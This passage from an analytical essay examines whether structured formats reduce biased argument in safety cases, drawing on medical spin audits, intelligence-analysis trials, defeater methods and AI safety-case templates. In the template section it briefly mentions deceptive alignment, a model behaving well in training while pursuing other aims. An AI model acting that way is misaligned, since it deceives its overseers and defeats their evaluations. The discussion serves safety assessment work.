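Few researchers have tested GSN or CAE directly, and Hobbs's experiment on notation and argument structure is the closest attempt so far. Medical journals and intelligence agencies also require fixed formats, and researchers in both fields have tested whether writers using them still slant their conclusions. The results are indirect evidence about safety cases, because each format shares only some features with a safety argument.

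### Favourable reports of failed trials

Many medical journals require a structured abstract, which summarises a study under fixed headings such as Background, Methods, Results and Conclusions. Like GSN's elements, the headings give each kind of statement its own place. But an abstract has no equivalent of GSN's arrows, so writers do not have to show which result supports which conclusion.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. They are supposed to specify in advance a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. If the difference in that outcome between groups is statistically non-significant, chance could plausibly explain it, and the trial has not shown that the treatment works. Some authors still make the treatment look effective, for example by stressing a secondary outcome that went well. Medical researchers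 call this form of persuasive framing "spin". It is easier to identify than persuasive framing in a safety case because the auditor knows that the main result was unfavourable.

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues developed a method for classifying spin and applied it to 72 published reports of trials with non-significant primary outcomes. They found spin in 68% of the abstracts and 61% of the main texts, according to *“Spin” in wound care research*. Figures from later audits vary widely. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found spin in about a third of abstracts in five leading journals, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 (78%). In allergy and immunology, Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025) found it in 35 of 66, as reported in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled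 Trials*. Some of the variation may come from the auditors' judgment, since a full and balanced account is not always easy to distinguish from a misleading one, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes.

In the dentistry audit, spin appeared in the conclusions of 39 abstracts and the results of 23, and only one abstract had spin in its results alone. The most common device in the results was to report that patients improved during treatment, without comparing them with the other group, who may have improved just as much. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, an audit of 93 trials, found 13 abstracts with an emphasis on a favourable secondary outcome in the results and ten with an emphasis on a favourable subgroup of patients. All these statements can be true and appear under the correct heading.

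GSN's arrows might expose some of this. If the authors had to draw "The treatment is effective" as a goal, a reader could see that only a secondary outcome supported it. But GSN's rules would not require them to include the failed primary outcome, just as the rules do not require the pump's maker to include a failed test.

These audits show that authors can mislead even in a format with headings. The auditors did not compare the abstracts with unstructured abstracts of the same trials, so the audits do not show whether headings reduce spin.

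Registering a trial before it starts may limit spin more than headings do, because it puts the primary outcome on public record and makes it harder to promote a different one later. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined the abstracts of 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant primary outcomes. The conclusions contained spin in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of the 26 unregistered trials (65%). With so few trials, this difference of 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −9 to 44).

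The type of spin differed more clearly. In all 17 unregistered trials with spin, the authors focused only on the treatment's effectiveness. Only seven of the 13 trials with spin that were registered in advance did the same, and the other six contained different types. This roughly fits the displacement hypothesis, since a rule that blocks one kind of framing leaves others available. But researchers who register early may be more careful in general, so the comparison cannot show that registration caused the difference.

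A regulator could use the idea by having the pump's maker file its failure-rate target and test plan before testing. Auditors could then check the finished safety case against both, which they cannot do if the maker chooses the target after seeing the results.

### How spin affects readers and reviewers

Boutron and colleagues also ran a randomised trial on readers, which *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* summarises. Cancer researchers read trial abstracts with or without spin, and those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial, by 0.71 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The true effect could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice that estimate.

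The same readers rated the trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, and were more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have noticed a weakness but still formed a better opinion of the treatment. If assessors react the same way, making the flaws in a safety case more visible may not stop its framing from influencing them. However, assessors have more time and more documents than someone reading an abstract. The trial also did not vary the headings, so it cannot show whether a structured format protects readers.

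Peer reviewers have a role closer to an assessor's, since they check articles before publication. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which peer reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the articles they reviewed, and 15% of the reviewers asked the authors to add spin. The paper says current reporting guidelines do not address spin directly, and it recommends writing guidelines that do and training reviewers to recognise it.

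Reviewers may judge a trial better when they have more than the authors' account of it. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* also describes a comparison of articles on antidepressants for anxiety with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of the same trials. Of 16 trials without positive results, three had published articles containing spin, and the FDA had judged all three trials questionable or negative. Three trials are very few, but they suggest that a regulator's own review can reach a sounder conclusion than the published article.

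### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations based on incomplete evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop them from favouring one explanation too early. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

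Suppose the infusion pump is late to stop during a test, and its engineers suspect either a weak battery or a software fault. A record that the pump was running on its battery fits both explanations, so it does not help them choose. A second late stop, this time on mains power, counts against the battery explanation. Engineers who had already blamed the battery might have taken the first record as confirmation and stopped investigating.

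Like CAE, ACH connects evidence to claims and records a judgement about each connection. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a description of the method, calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" that leaves an audit trail. Unlike a core GSN or CAE argument, an ACH matrix puts rival claims side by side. So if structure alone can reduce confirmation bias, ACH should be more likely to do so than a diagram with one favourable claim at the top.

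*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of ACH on 24 employees of a research company. The researchers published the study again in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. Participants weighed three hypotheses about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds, arranged so that the friction hypothesis looked weak at first but strongest by the end. Half filled in an ACH matrix as they read, while the other half read the evidence and rated it afterwards.

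Participants in both groups gave more weight to evidence for the hypotheses they already favoured. The correlation between their confidence in a hypothesis and their ratings of the next round of evidence was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rarely mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour. ACH did not significantly help them abandon their first impressions, and both groups still had the most confidence in the ramming hypothesis at the end.

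ACH did seem to help beginners. Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, not a significant difference. Each subgroup had only five to seven people, and the statistical test counted each person nine times, so the benefit to beginners is much less certain than the published p-value suggests.

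Participants also sometimes treated evidence as bearing on a hypothesis when the researchers had judged it irrelevant. Those without ACH took the evidence as support in 61 of 78 such mistakes, compared with 53 of 101 for those with ACH. The matrix did not reduce the number of these mistakes, but it made them less one-sided. This result may be more relevant to safety arguments, because irrelevant support was also the most common fault in the GSN diagrams that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed. Asking whether each item supports a claim, counts against it or does neither might therefore be a useful addition to GSN.

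### What analysts did with the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 items of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe had a 46% chance of being his.

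| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished between tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their earlier judgements | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
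| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The smaller totals leave out untrained analysts whose notes did not allow the comparison.

The training made analysts more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) also found no improvement from ACH in the same analysts' probability estimates. Statistically adjusting the estimates and combining those of several analysts reduced the error by 61%.

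ACH includes no step for using population shares, and only three of the trained analysts used them, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. People following a format may leave out relevant facts because it has no place for them. Core GSN could lead people to leave out unfavourable test results for the same reason.

Nine of the trained analysts also reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Habli and Kelly warn that a diagram may not match the reasoning behind a safety case, and this seems realistic even when the same person produces both. An assessor who checked only the matrix would have checked something these analysts had not fully relied on.

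The trial was a limited test of ACH's effect on confirmation bias. The researchers supplied all four hypotheses, so analysts did not need a method for thinking of alternatives. A drafter who has to think of what could go wrong with a new pump faces a harder task. The researchers also told the untrained group to consider every hypothesis and explain why they had rejected the others, which is itself a fairly strong defence against bias. Only four of the 20 untrained analysts whose method was clear had relied solely on supporting evidence, so ACH had little bias to remove.

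Maegherman, Ask and colleagues had a similar problem in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021). They gave 191 law students information about either ACH or biases in general, followed by a criminal case with one main suspect. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so neither showed the expected bias. The students also failed to apply ACH properly.

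Organisations also change the method. Dhami and colleagues describe a handbook in which the UK Ministry of Defence tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This drops Heuer's central rule of counting the evidence against each hypothesis, but analysts who follow the handbook would still believe they were using ACH. A regulator that requires GSN or CAE would likewise need to check how drafters use it, because the finished diagram may not show which steps they skipped.

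### Experts hired by one side

Drafters of safety cases often work for one side, which makes them more like expert witnesses than intelligence analysts. Otzipka and Volbert, in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, review research on adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to favour the side that hired them.

In experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, participants played expert witnesses and received letters from either the defence or the prosecution. The letters alone shifted their assessments. Telling participants to consider information both for and against the witness's reliability did not remove the bias, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios. Arbiyah and colleagues then presented an alternative scenario before participants read the case file, but this did not change the participants' evaluations either.

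These results are discouraging for any format that only reminds a company's own writer to consider the other side. However, the participants were playing a role, and they judged a witness's statement rather than an engineered system.

### Formats closer to an argument diagram

An ACH matrix does not show how one claim supports another. Murukannaiah and colleagues brought it closer to CAE with a version called Arg-ACH, in which users state their conclusions and premises and answer critical questions about each argument. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students trained to use software for either ordinary ACH or Arg-ACH. The Arg-ACH group searched more completely, made their assumptions more explicit and reasoned in a more repeatable way.

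A CAE side-claim is also meant to make assumptions explicit, so this is modest evidence that such prompts can work. But the comparison was between two structured methods and did not test whether either is better than prose.

Visual displays may also affect confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment by Cook and Smallman (2008) in which graphical displays reduced the attention that naval personnel paid to confirming evidence. This suggests that diagrams don't inevitably make readers more one-sided, though the finding may not apply to core GSN diagrams, which mostly display support for a claim.

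Dhami and colleagues could not tell whether Arg-ACH would reduce confirmation bias or make judgements more accurate. More complete reasoning does not guarantee either. In their trial, 23 of the 25 analysts trained in ACH identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the 25 untrained analysts, but about a third of each group chose the right tribe.

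## Writing objections into the case

A core GSN diagram has no obvious place for the test in which the infusion pump stopped late on a weak battery. Several groups have tried to provide one by letting drafters write objections, which engineers call defeaters, into the argument itself. The groups hope that drafters who have to record doubts will look for them, and that assessors will then see what the drafters found.

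### Three kinds of defeater

The term "defeater" comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied reasonable arguments that new information can overturn. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) applied his ideas to assurance cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They write such an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the other letters are defeaters. The dots are important because nobody can be sure that the list of exceptions is complete.

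Their example, adapted from Toulmin, is "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen". The table sets it beside "The pump passed 500 overdose tests, so it stops before it delivers an overdose".

| Defeater | What it attacks | Harry | The pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | A pump on a ward delivered an overdose |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was actually born in London | The testers had loaded a different version of the software |
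| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Harry's parents were both foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda | Every test ran on mains power, but wards also use the battery |

A rebutting defeater, if true, makes the claim false, while the other two only remove support for it. Harry could still have become a citizen later by living in Britain, and the pump may still work on its battery.

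Undercutting defeaters are probably the hardest to spot in a diagram, because every box can be true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of an argument that a driver must be breaking the speed limit because the car is doing 80 mph. The speed is correct, but the car is on a private road.

### Confidence as doubts removed

Goodenough and his co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method on these three kinds of doubt and later named it eliminative argumentation. It rests on Francis Bacon's idea, developed by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, that a hypothesis earns confidence as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. If the drafter has listed *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, confidence in the claim is "*i* out of *n*", written *i*/*n*.

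The score is a count of the doubts eliminated out of the total, not a percentage. Goodenough and colleagues insist that 2/4 does not reduce to 1/2, because two doubts remain in the first case and only one in the second. A score of 0/4 means only that nobody has yet eliminated any of the doubts, so the claim may still be true.

One demonstration of the method uses a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that would show up every time the block runs. One test runs three of the blocks successfully. This eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters, so confidence is 3/4.

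There are also three reasons to doubt the test result: the method for judging whether the test succeeded may be wrong, the result may belong to a different version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. If the engineers can eliminate two of these doubts, confidence in the test result is 2/3. Whoever listed the blocks may also have missed one, which is an undercutting defeater. An ordinary GSN diagram of the same argument shows two claims and one successful test, but none of these doubts.

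Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives a more realistic example, in which a drafter claims that a system is acceptably reliable because static analysis found no coding errors. The analysis could have missed errors if the tool cannot detect some kinds, engineers used it incorrectly, a reviewer overlooked a real error, or some of the code was never analysed. A drafter could eliminate all four doubts and still have a weak argument, because static analysis does not detect timing errors, a confusing user interface or mistaken requirements. Listing doubts about the evidence separately from doubts about whether it supports the claim makes it harder to pass off sound evidence as sufficient.

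The count is easy to inflate, though. Suppose the pump's drafter has listed two doubts, one about the weak battery and one about air bubbles, and has eliminated only the second. Confidence is 1/2. The drafter then adds ten trivial doubts about labels and power leads, eliminates them all, and reports 11/12. Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading this fraction as a percentage, but a hurried assessor probably would. The list is more useful than the count because it shows that the remaining doubt is about the battery.

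When evidence contradicts a claim, Goodenough allows the developer to fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the reported error was not an error, or accept lower confidence. All of these can be legitimate, but restricting the claim is also an easy way to set aside unfavorable evidence. If the goal becomes "The pump stops in time on mains power", the late stop no longer contradicts it, but patients are safer only if nurses keep the pump plugged in.

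### Challenges in GSN version 3

The 2021 version of the GSN standard includes an optional "dialectic" extension for recording objections. The drafter writes an objection as a goal or solution and draws a dashed arrow, called a Challenges link, from it to its target. The target can be any element or link in the diagram, including another challenge. If the challenge succeeds, the drafter puts a cross over the target.

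The notation lets a reader follow a whole dispute. For the pump, a solution node labelled "Weak-battery test report" could challenge the goal "The pump stops before it delivers an overdose", which would then get a cross. If an investigation later found that the tester's timer was faulty, the investigation report could challenge the test report, and the cross would move from the goal to the test report.

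The working group warns drafters to aim a challenge at the right part of the argument, because they can easily attack sound evidence when the problem is the inference drawn from it. If several goals support another goal, a challenger can dispute the inference between them only if a strategy node represents it. Strategies are optional in GSN, so the challenger may have to add one before objecting.

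Under the standard, experts judge what follows from a successful challenge. In one example, three goals support a higher one, and counter-evidence defeats the third, which concerns field experience. The experts decide that the higher goal is still valid but less well supported. This is reasonable in the example, but a drafter under pressure could say the same about almost any defeated branch. Under the guidance, drafters should at least record their reasons.

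The drafter also decides whether readers of the finished case see the challenges. According to the guidance, drafters can leave them in the diagram, hide them with software, or keep them in an earlier version. One reason given for leaving them in is "to add strength" to the argument, so recording objections can also be a way to persuade. A diagram with six crossed-out objections looks more thorough than one with none, even if the drafter picked six that were easy to answer.

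The standard's terms may add to the confusion because it distinguishes "rebuttal" from "undercutting" in two ways. Its advice on reviewing separates them by what an objection attacks, roughly as in Pollock's work, while its advice on the dialectic extension separates them by whether the objection is a goal or a solution. The working group acknowledges the inconsistency and says it will resolve it in the next version.

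### Doubts that block completion

Assurance 2.0, which also asks for deductive steps, gives drafters less discretion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* that a finished case must have no unrefuted defeaters except those the case identifies as residual risks.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe their prototype software, Clarissa, in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. In Clarissa, each claim is true, false or unsupported. When someone attaches a doubt to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, become unsupported, even if there is no evidence for the doubt yet. The claims do not become false, because a doubt may call a claim into question without contradicting it.

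If a colleague attached "The pump may stop late on a weak battery" to the overdose goal, the whole case would therefore be incomplete. The drafter would have to refute the doubt, change the pump or revise the argument. Under GSN's rules, by contrast, the drafter could leave a cross on one branch and still judge the top goal valid.

A determined drafter can still get past an inconvenient doubt. The software lets a user mark a defeater as "addressed", with a written explanation, before anyone has fully worked out the argument against it. The drafter can also accept the doubt as a residual risk. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) divides such doubts into significant, minor and negligible. Significant doubts cannot remain in a finished case, while ten minor ones might be acceptable but not a hundred. A drafter who wanted to play down the weak battery would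 call that doubt minor. But the case would still record the doubt and its label, so an assessor could dispute the label, which is impossible if the drafter leaves the battery out.

### Evidence that barely discriminates

Assurance 2.0 also tells drafters to compare each claim with its counterclaim, the statement that the claim is false. Good evidence should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Confirmation measures express this as a number. In the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, which came up earlier in connection with the pump's 10,000 hours of testing, E is the evidence and C is the claim:

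(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to zero for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the pump's hazard log is complete, and the evidence is a report that qualified engineers signed to approve the log. If the log is complete, the chance of getting such a report might be 95%. But engineers who overlook the same hazards that are missing from the log would probably approve it too, so the chance might be 90% if the log is incomplete. The measure is (0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.03.

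Now suppose a separate team of nurses and engineers spends a month looking for hazards missing from the log and finds none. If the log is complete, the chance of this result might again be 95%. If it is incomplete, the team would probably find something, so the chance of finding nothing might be only 10%. The measure is (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.81.

An assessor who began with 50% confidence in the hazard log should have only about 51% after reading the approval report, but about 90% after the month-long search. A GSN diagram shows both as circles beneath the same goal, and "Hazard log approval report" may even sound more official.

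The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on how the drafter selected it. In the earlier example of five analyses, the measure is 0.5 if the drafter chose the favourable one in advance, but only about 0.09 if the drafter went through them until one came out favourable.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example involving a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether each result is correct. Engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, and this is the evidence that it is sound. The evidence seems fairly strong until someone asks whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, the validation provides no information about how the oracle handles the new ones, and without further evidence the measure is zero.

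They also point out in their report on confidence that assessors can be confident after seeing the evidence simply because they were confident beforehand. This seems especially relevant to systems like the Nimrod, which people already believed to be safe. An assessor who asks only "How sure am I now?" may credit the evidence for a belief it did nothing to justify.

Another of their examples comes from the Second World War. American bombers returned from combat with an average of 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures came only from aircraft that had survived, and one would expect few holes in their engines if hits there usually brought the aircraft down. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where there were no holes. Someone could have drawn a well-formed diagram that used these accurate measurements to support the wrong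 conclusion, that the fuselage needed the extra armour.

A confirmation measure depends on someone's estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. If the drafter lowers the estimated chance that engineers would approve an incomplete log from 90% to 30%, the score for the approval report rises from 0.03 to 0.52. The measure is useful mainly because the drafter has to consider whether an unsafe pump would have produced the same report. An assessor can ask the same question without calculating anything.

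### A case for the opposite conclusion

Besides counterclaims about individual pieces of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest developing an entire counter-case, which argues that the main claim of the safety case is false. They would consider giving this job to a different team, whose viewpoint might produce challenges that the original drafters did not expect.

The top claim of the pump's counter-case might be "The pump is not acceptably safe for use on wards". One serious, unresolved problem would be enough to support this claim, so the counter-case would not need to match the original case branch by branch. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability but a defender has to protect against all of them. The people writing the counter-case would therefore have a good reason to follow up the late stop, which the original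 drafters had a reason to leave alone.

A team that works completely independently of the original argument may produce a counter-case with a very different structure, and many of its objections may not apply. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the existing case instead. The second team turns each doubt that the drafters say they have dealt with into a claim in the counter-case, and attacks each of the original claims. This keeps the two cases comparable, but it also gives the original drafters some influence over what the second team considers. If the first case never mentions air bubbles, for example, a team that works through it line by line may miss them too.

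Counter-cases are still more of a proposal than an established method. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that their usefulness was still to be evaluated as Assurance 2.0 came into use. Their later work allows a drafter to refute "the system is unsafe", as eliminative argumentation does, but they generally prefer a positive argument that the system is safe. The difference may be smaller than it sounds. They concede that an argument over hazards really amounts to "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", because nobody can know that every hazard is on the list.

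### Twenty missed problems at BlackBerry QNX

The best practical evidence for writing doubts into a case comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. According to Hobbs, the company prepared assurance cases for the system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Each time, it wrote one version in GSN for its auditors and another as a Bayesian belief network for its own safety engineers. The auditors were satisfied, and the system received its safety certificates.

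For the 2018 certification, QNX added eliminative argumentation to GSN and dropped the Bayesian version. Engineers had to record every doubt they could think of about the claims, the evidence and the links between them, then try to eliminate each one. They eliminated most of the doubts, but the exercise also uncovered more than twenty problems that the company had missed in its procedures and in the product's design and implementation. QNX could fix some immediately, but others needed longer and led to thirteen concession requests to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, the company admits that it does not comply with part of the standard and sets out a plan to fix this.

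One problem concerned code reviews, where programmers had to publish static analysis results with each change they submitted. In earlier years, the people preparing the case had asked programmers whether they followed this rule. They said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews seemed to confirm it. In 2018 the question became whether anyone could think of an occasion when the process was *not* followed. Some programmers then said they had been concerned for some time. The results always accompanied the first version of a change, but if reviewers asked for corrections, programmers did not always publish new results with the later versions.

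Hobbs accepts that this problem might not be important in itself. The programmers had considered it too minor to report through the company's safety procedures, and nobody had asked them a question that would have brought it up. The new method also showed that QNX did not always send customers its regular list of safety-related bugs on time, and that its tests with injected faults did not fully represent the random errors that occur in real use.

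These results suggest that a case can satisfy auditors repeatedly while people inside the company know of problems that are not in it. They also suggest that giving engineers a place to record doubts is not enough. QNX's engineers could already express doubts in the Bayesian network, even as numbers, and this had not exposed the problems. The change in 2018 was a new question, "When did this go wrong?", which a company could ask without using GSN or any other diagram.

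The evidence is limited. It is a company's own account of a method it had chosen, written by an engineer who had already criticised GSN for encouraging confirmation bias. There was no control group, such as a second team reviewing the product in 2018 with the old questions. A fresh and energetic review might have found some of the problems whatever its method, and Hobbs himself says ordinary audits could have found the three he describes. He does not say how serious most of the problems were or how long they had existed, so some may have arisen after the 2016 case. It is also unknown how many problems the new method missed.

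The effort involved is hard to judge. Hobbs reports a significant reduction in work because one case replaced two. But a company that had only written a GSN case would have no second case to drop, so collecting and investigating doubts would probably take extra time.

### Who chooses the doubts?

The main objection to all these devices is that the drafter still decides which doubts to write down. Someone who chose favourable evidence for the pump could just as easily choose weak objections. The case might record and refute doubts about the alarm's volume, the screen's brightness and the accuracy of the test clock, but never mention the battery. The drafter would appear to have been hard on the pump, and an assessor might trust the case more than if it had contained no objections.

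An honest drafter can also leave out a doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for assumptions that people make without noticing. An engineer who has always tested pumps at a bench with a power socket may not realise that "The pump is plugged in" is an assumption, and so will not list a doubt about it.

One reply is to bring in other people. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent external reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that they usually become involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors can attach their own doubts, and if the two sides cannot agree about a doubt, each can develop an argument for its position. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also recommends review within the company, by people who have kept some distance from the case or who can imagine being responsible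 for accepting it. It notes that those who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe. QNX's experience supports this, since the programmers who knew about the missing results were insiders who only needed to be asked.

Using more than one challenger also lets a drafter estimate how many doubts everyone has missed. Suppose two teams look for doubts about the pump separately, and one finds 12 and the other 10, with four on both lists. By the method used earlier for the two fallacy reviewers, the total would be about 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. The teams have found 18 different doubts, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious doubts. A drafter working alone cannot make this estimate, however many objections they have resolved.

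Some of the questions can also come from a standard list. Bloomfield and Rushby describe work on argument schemes, which are outlines of common types of argument, each with its own critical questions. An argument from expert opinion, for instance, comes with six, including how credible the expert is as a source. A drafter who cites an expert's approval of the hazard log would have to answer all six, and an assessor could see if an answer was missing. A standard list stops the drafter from choosing only convenient questions, though its questions are too general to identify the weak battery. Bloomfield and Rushby are also exploring ways to generate some kinds of defeater automatically.

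The case can record the search for doubts as well as its results. Bloomfield and Rushby want this search to be as systematic and well documented as hazard analysis, though Bloomfield and colleagues leave the method to a separate document. They stop searching when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, but someone still has to judge which doubts are credible. The working group calls the search for counter-evidence open-ended and one of the hardest parts of developing an argument.

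A record of the search could become mere paperwork, like the hazard log that two incompetent engineers wrote and checked. It is most useful when an assessor can verify its details. "The team considered all credible doubts" is no better than "All credible hazards have been identified". If the team instead records that it asked twelve nurses whether the pump had ever stopped late, read every test report since the first prototype and did not look at battery returns, the assessor can speak to the nurses, count the reports and ask for the returns.

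## How a misleading case can satisfy a template

Drafters can leave out doubts they would rather not discuss, so a regulator may want to decide which claims every safety case must contain. It can do this with a template, a ready-made argument structure with blanks for the drafter to fill in. Safety engineers also call templates "patterns", though some use that word only for smaller fragments that fit into a larger case.

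### What a template fixes

Much of the recent work on templates concerns artificial intelligence. Developers change their models often, and many people who must argue that a model is safe have never written a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring gaps. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline, without giving a threshold or establishing that the baseline was safe. Many cited tests without stating how independent, recent or repeatable the tests were. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

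Lee and colleagues responded with a set of CAE templates. Drafters who use one must state any threshold or comparison system, the quality standards for the evidence, and the changes that would require a new review. The table shows their template for a system that has to stay within numerical limits.

| Part of the case | What the template fixes | What the drafter supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system meets defined safety thresholds in a stated context | The system, the thresholds and the context |
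| Breakdown | Each threshold has a measurement tied to it | The measurements |
| Combining results | A formula, declared in advance, that allows for uncertainty | The formula |
| Choice of thresholds | A justification consistent with policy or regulation | The policy and the reasons |
| Evidence | Definitions, test data, reports and summaries of independent reviews | Their contents |

The main benefit of a template is that it shows a missing claim as an empty box, unlike free prose or a diagram that the drafter designs. An assessor can notice the empty box without knowing much about the subject.

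Suppose a regulator had seen earlier infusion pumps fail on weak batteries. It could issue a template that requires the claim "The pump stops in time on every power source that wards use". The maker whose pump stopped late would have to leave the box empty, write something false or address the battery problem.

The benefit extends only to claims the template's author thought of. If the author never considered air bubbles in the tubing, every manufacturer can leave them out and still submit a case that satisfies the template.

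### What it leaves blank

A template can require a box for safety requirements, but someone still has to decide what goes in it, and that content can matter more than the structure. Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to the requirements or to the analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing.

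*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a GSN example for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its top goal is "{Frontier AI System} does not lead to {catastrophic impact} in {operational context}", and the drafter defines the terms in brackets. One item of supporting evidence is an "X% decrease" in harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with earlier models. Any positive value of X fits the template. If an earlier model gave harmful answers to 400 out of 1,000 test requests, an 80% decrease would sound impressive but still leave 80 harmful answers.

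The same diagram includes two published definitions of deceptive alignment (roughly, a model behaving well in training while pursuing other aims), and the drafter picks one. Several goals also state that a danger is "sufficiently controlled" without defining "sufficiently".

Feakins and colleagues meant the diagram as an illustration and would object to its use as a form. They criticise a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are "not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules". They worry about "paper safety", where a document only confirms a decision the company has already made. They are probably right about warrants, since the reason a test result matters can differ between systems. Their objection is less persuasive for thresholds, because the drafter will set any threshold that nobody else has set.

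They also found a missing warrant in a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The template rests the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A developer could fill in the evidence box with excellent tests and never explain why a model that fails those tests could not invent an attack the testers had not thought of.

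### A template filled in by its authors

Lee and colleagues demonstrate one of their templates on a government pilot scheme for scoring suppliers' bids. Two people normally score each bid, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of them. There are no official correct scores to compare with, so a drafter using the template argues that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one.

The top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the human one. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The acceptance threshold was 5%, and Lee and colleagues conclude that organisations can safely adopt the system.

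It isn't clear what the 5% threshold applies to. The symbol Δ first stands for the difference between the two rates, which is −0.2 percentage points, but later stands for the AI pairs' own rate of 2.8%. If the threshold applies to the difference, the AI pairs could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still count as no worse than people, whose rate is 3%; if it applies to the AI pairs' rate, the limit is 5%. The published result passes on either reading, but a drafter whose system scored 7% could pass by choosing the first.

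The evidence is also much narrower than the claim. The template's measure of risk covers nine qualities, including security, privacy and fairness, but the only numerical results are the rates of inconsistency. Consistency doesn't establish fairness, since two reviewers who both favour large suppliers could agree on every bid and be unfair every time. The difference between the rates is also small, at less than half a bid in 200.

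Lee and colleagues wrote the example to show how the template works, and there is no sign that they meant to mislead. But the example shows that careful people can fill in every field and still reach a conclusion that goes well beyond their evidence.
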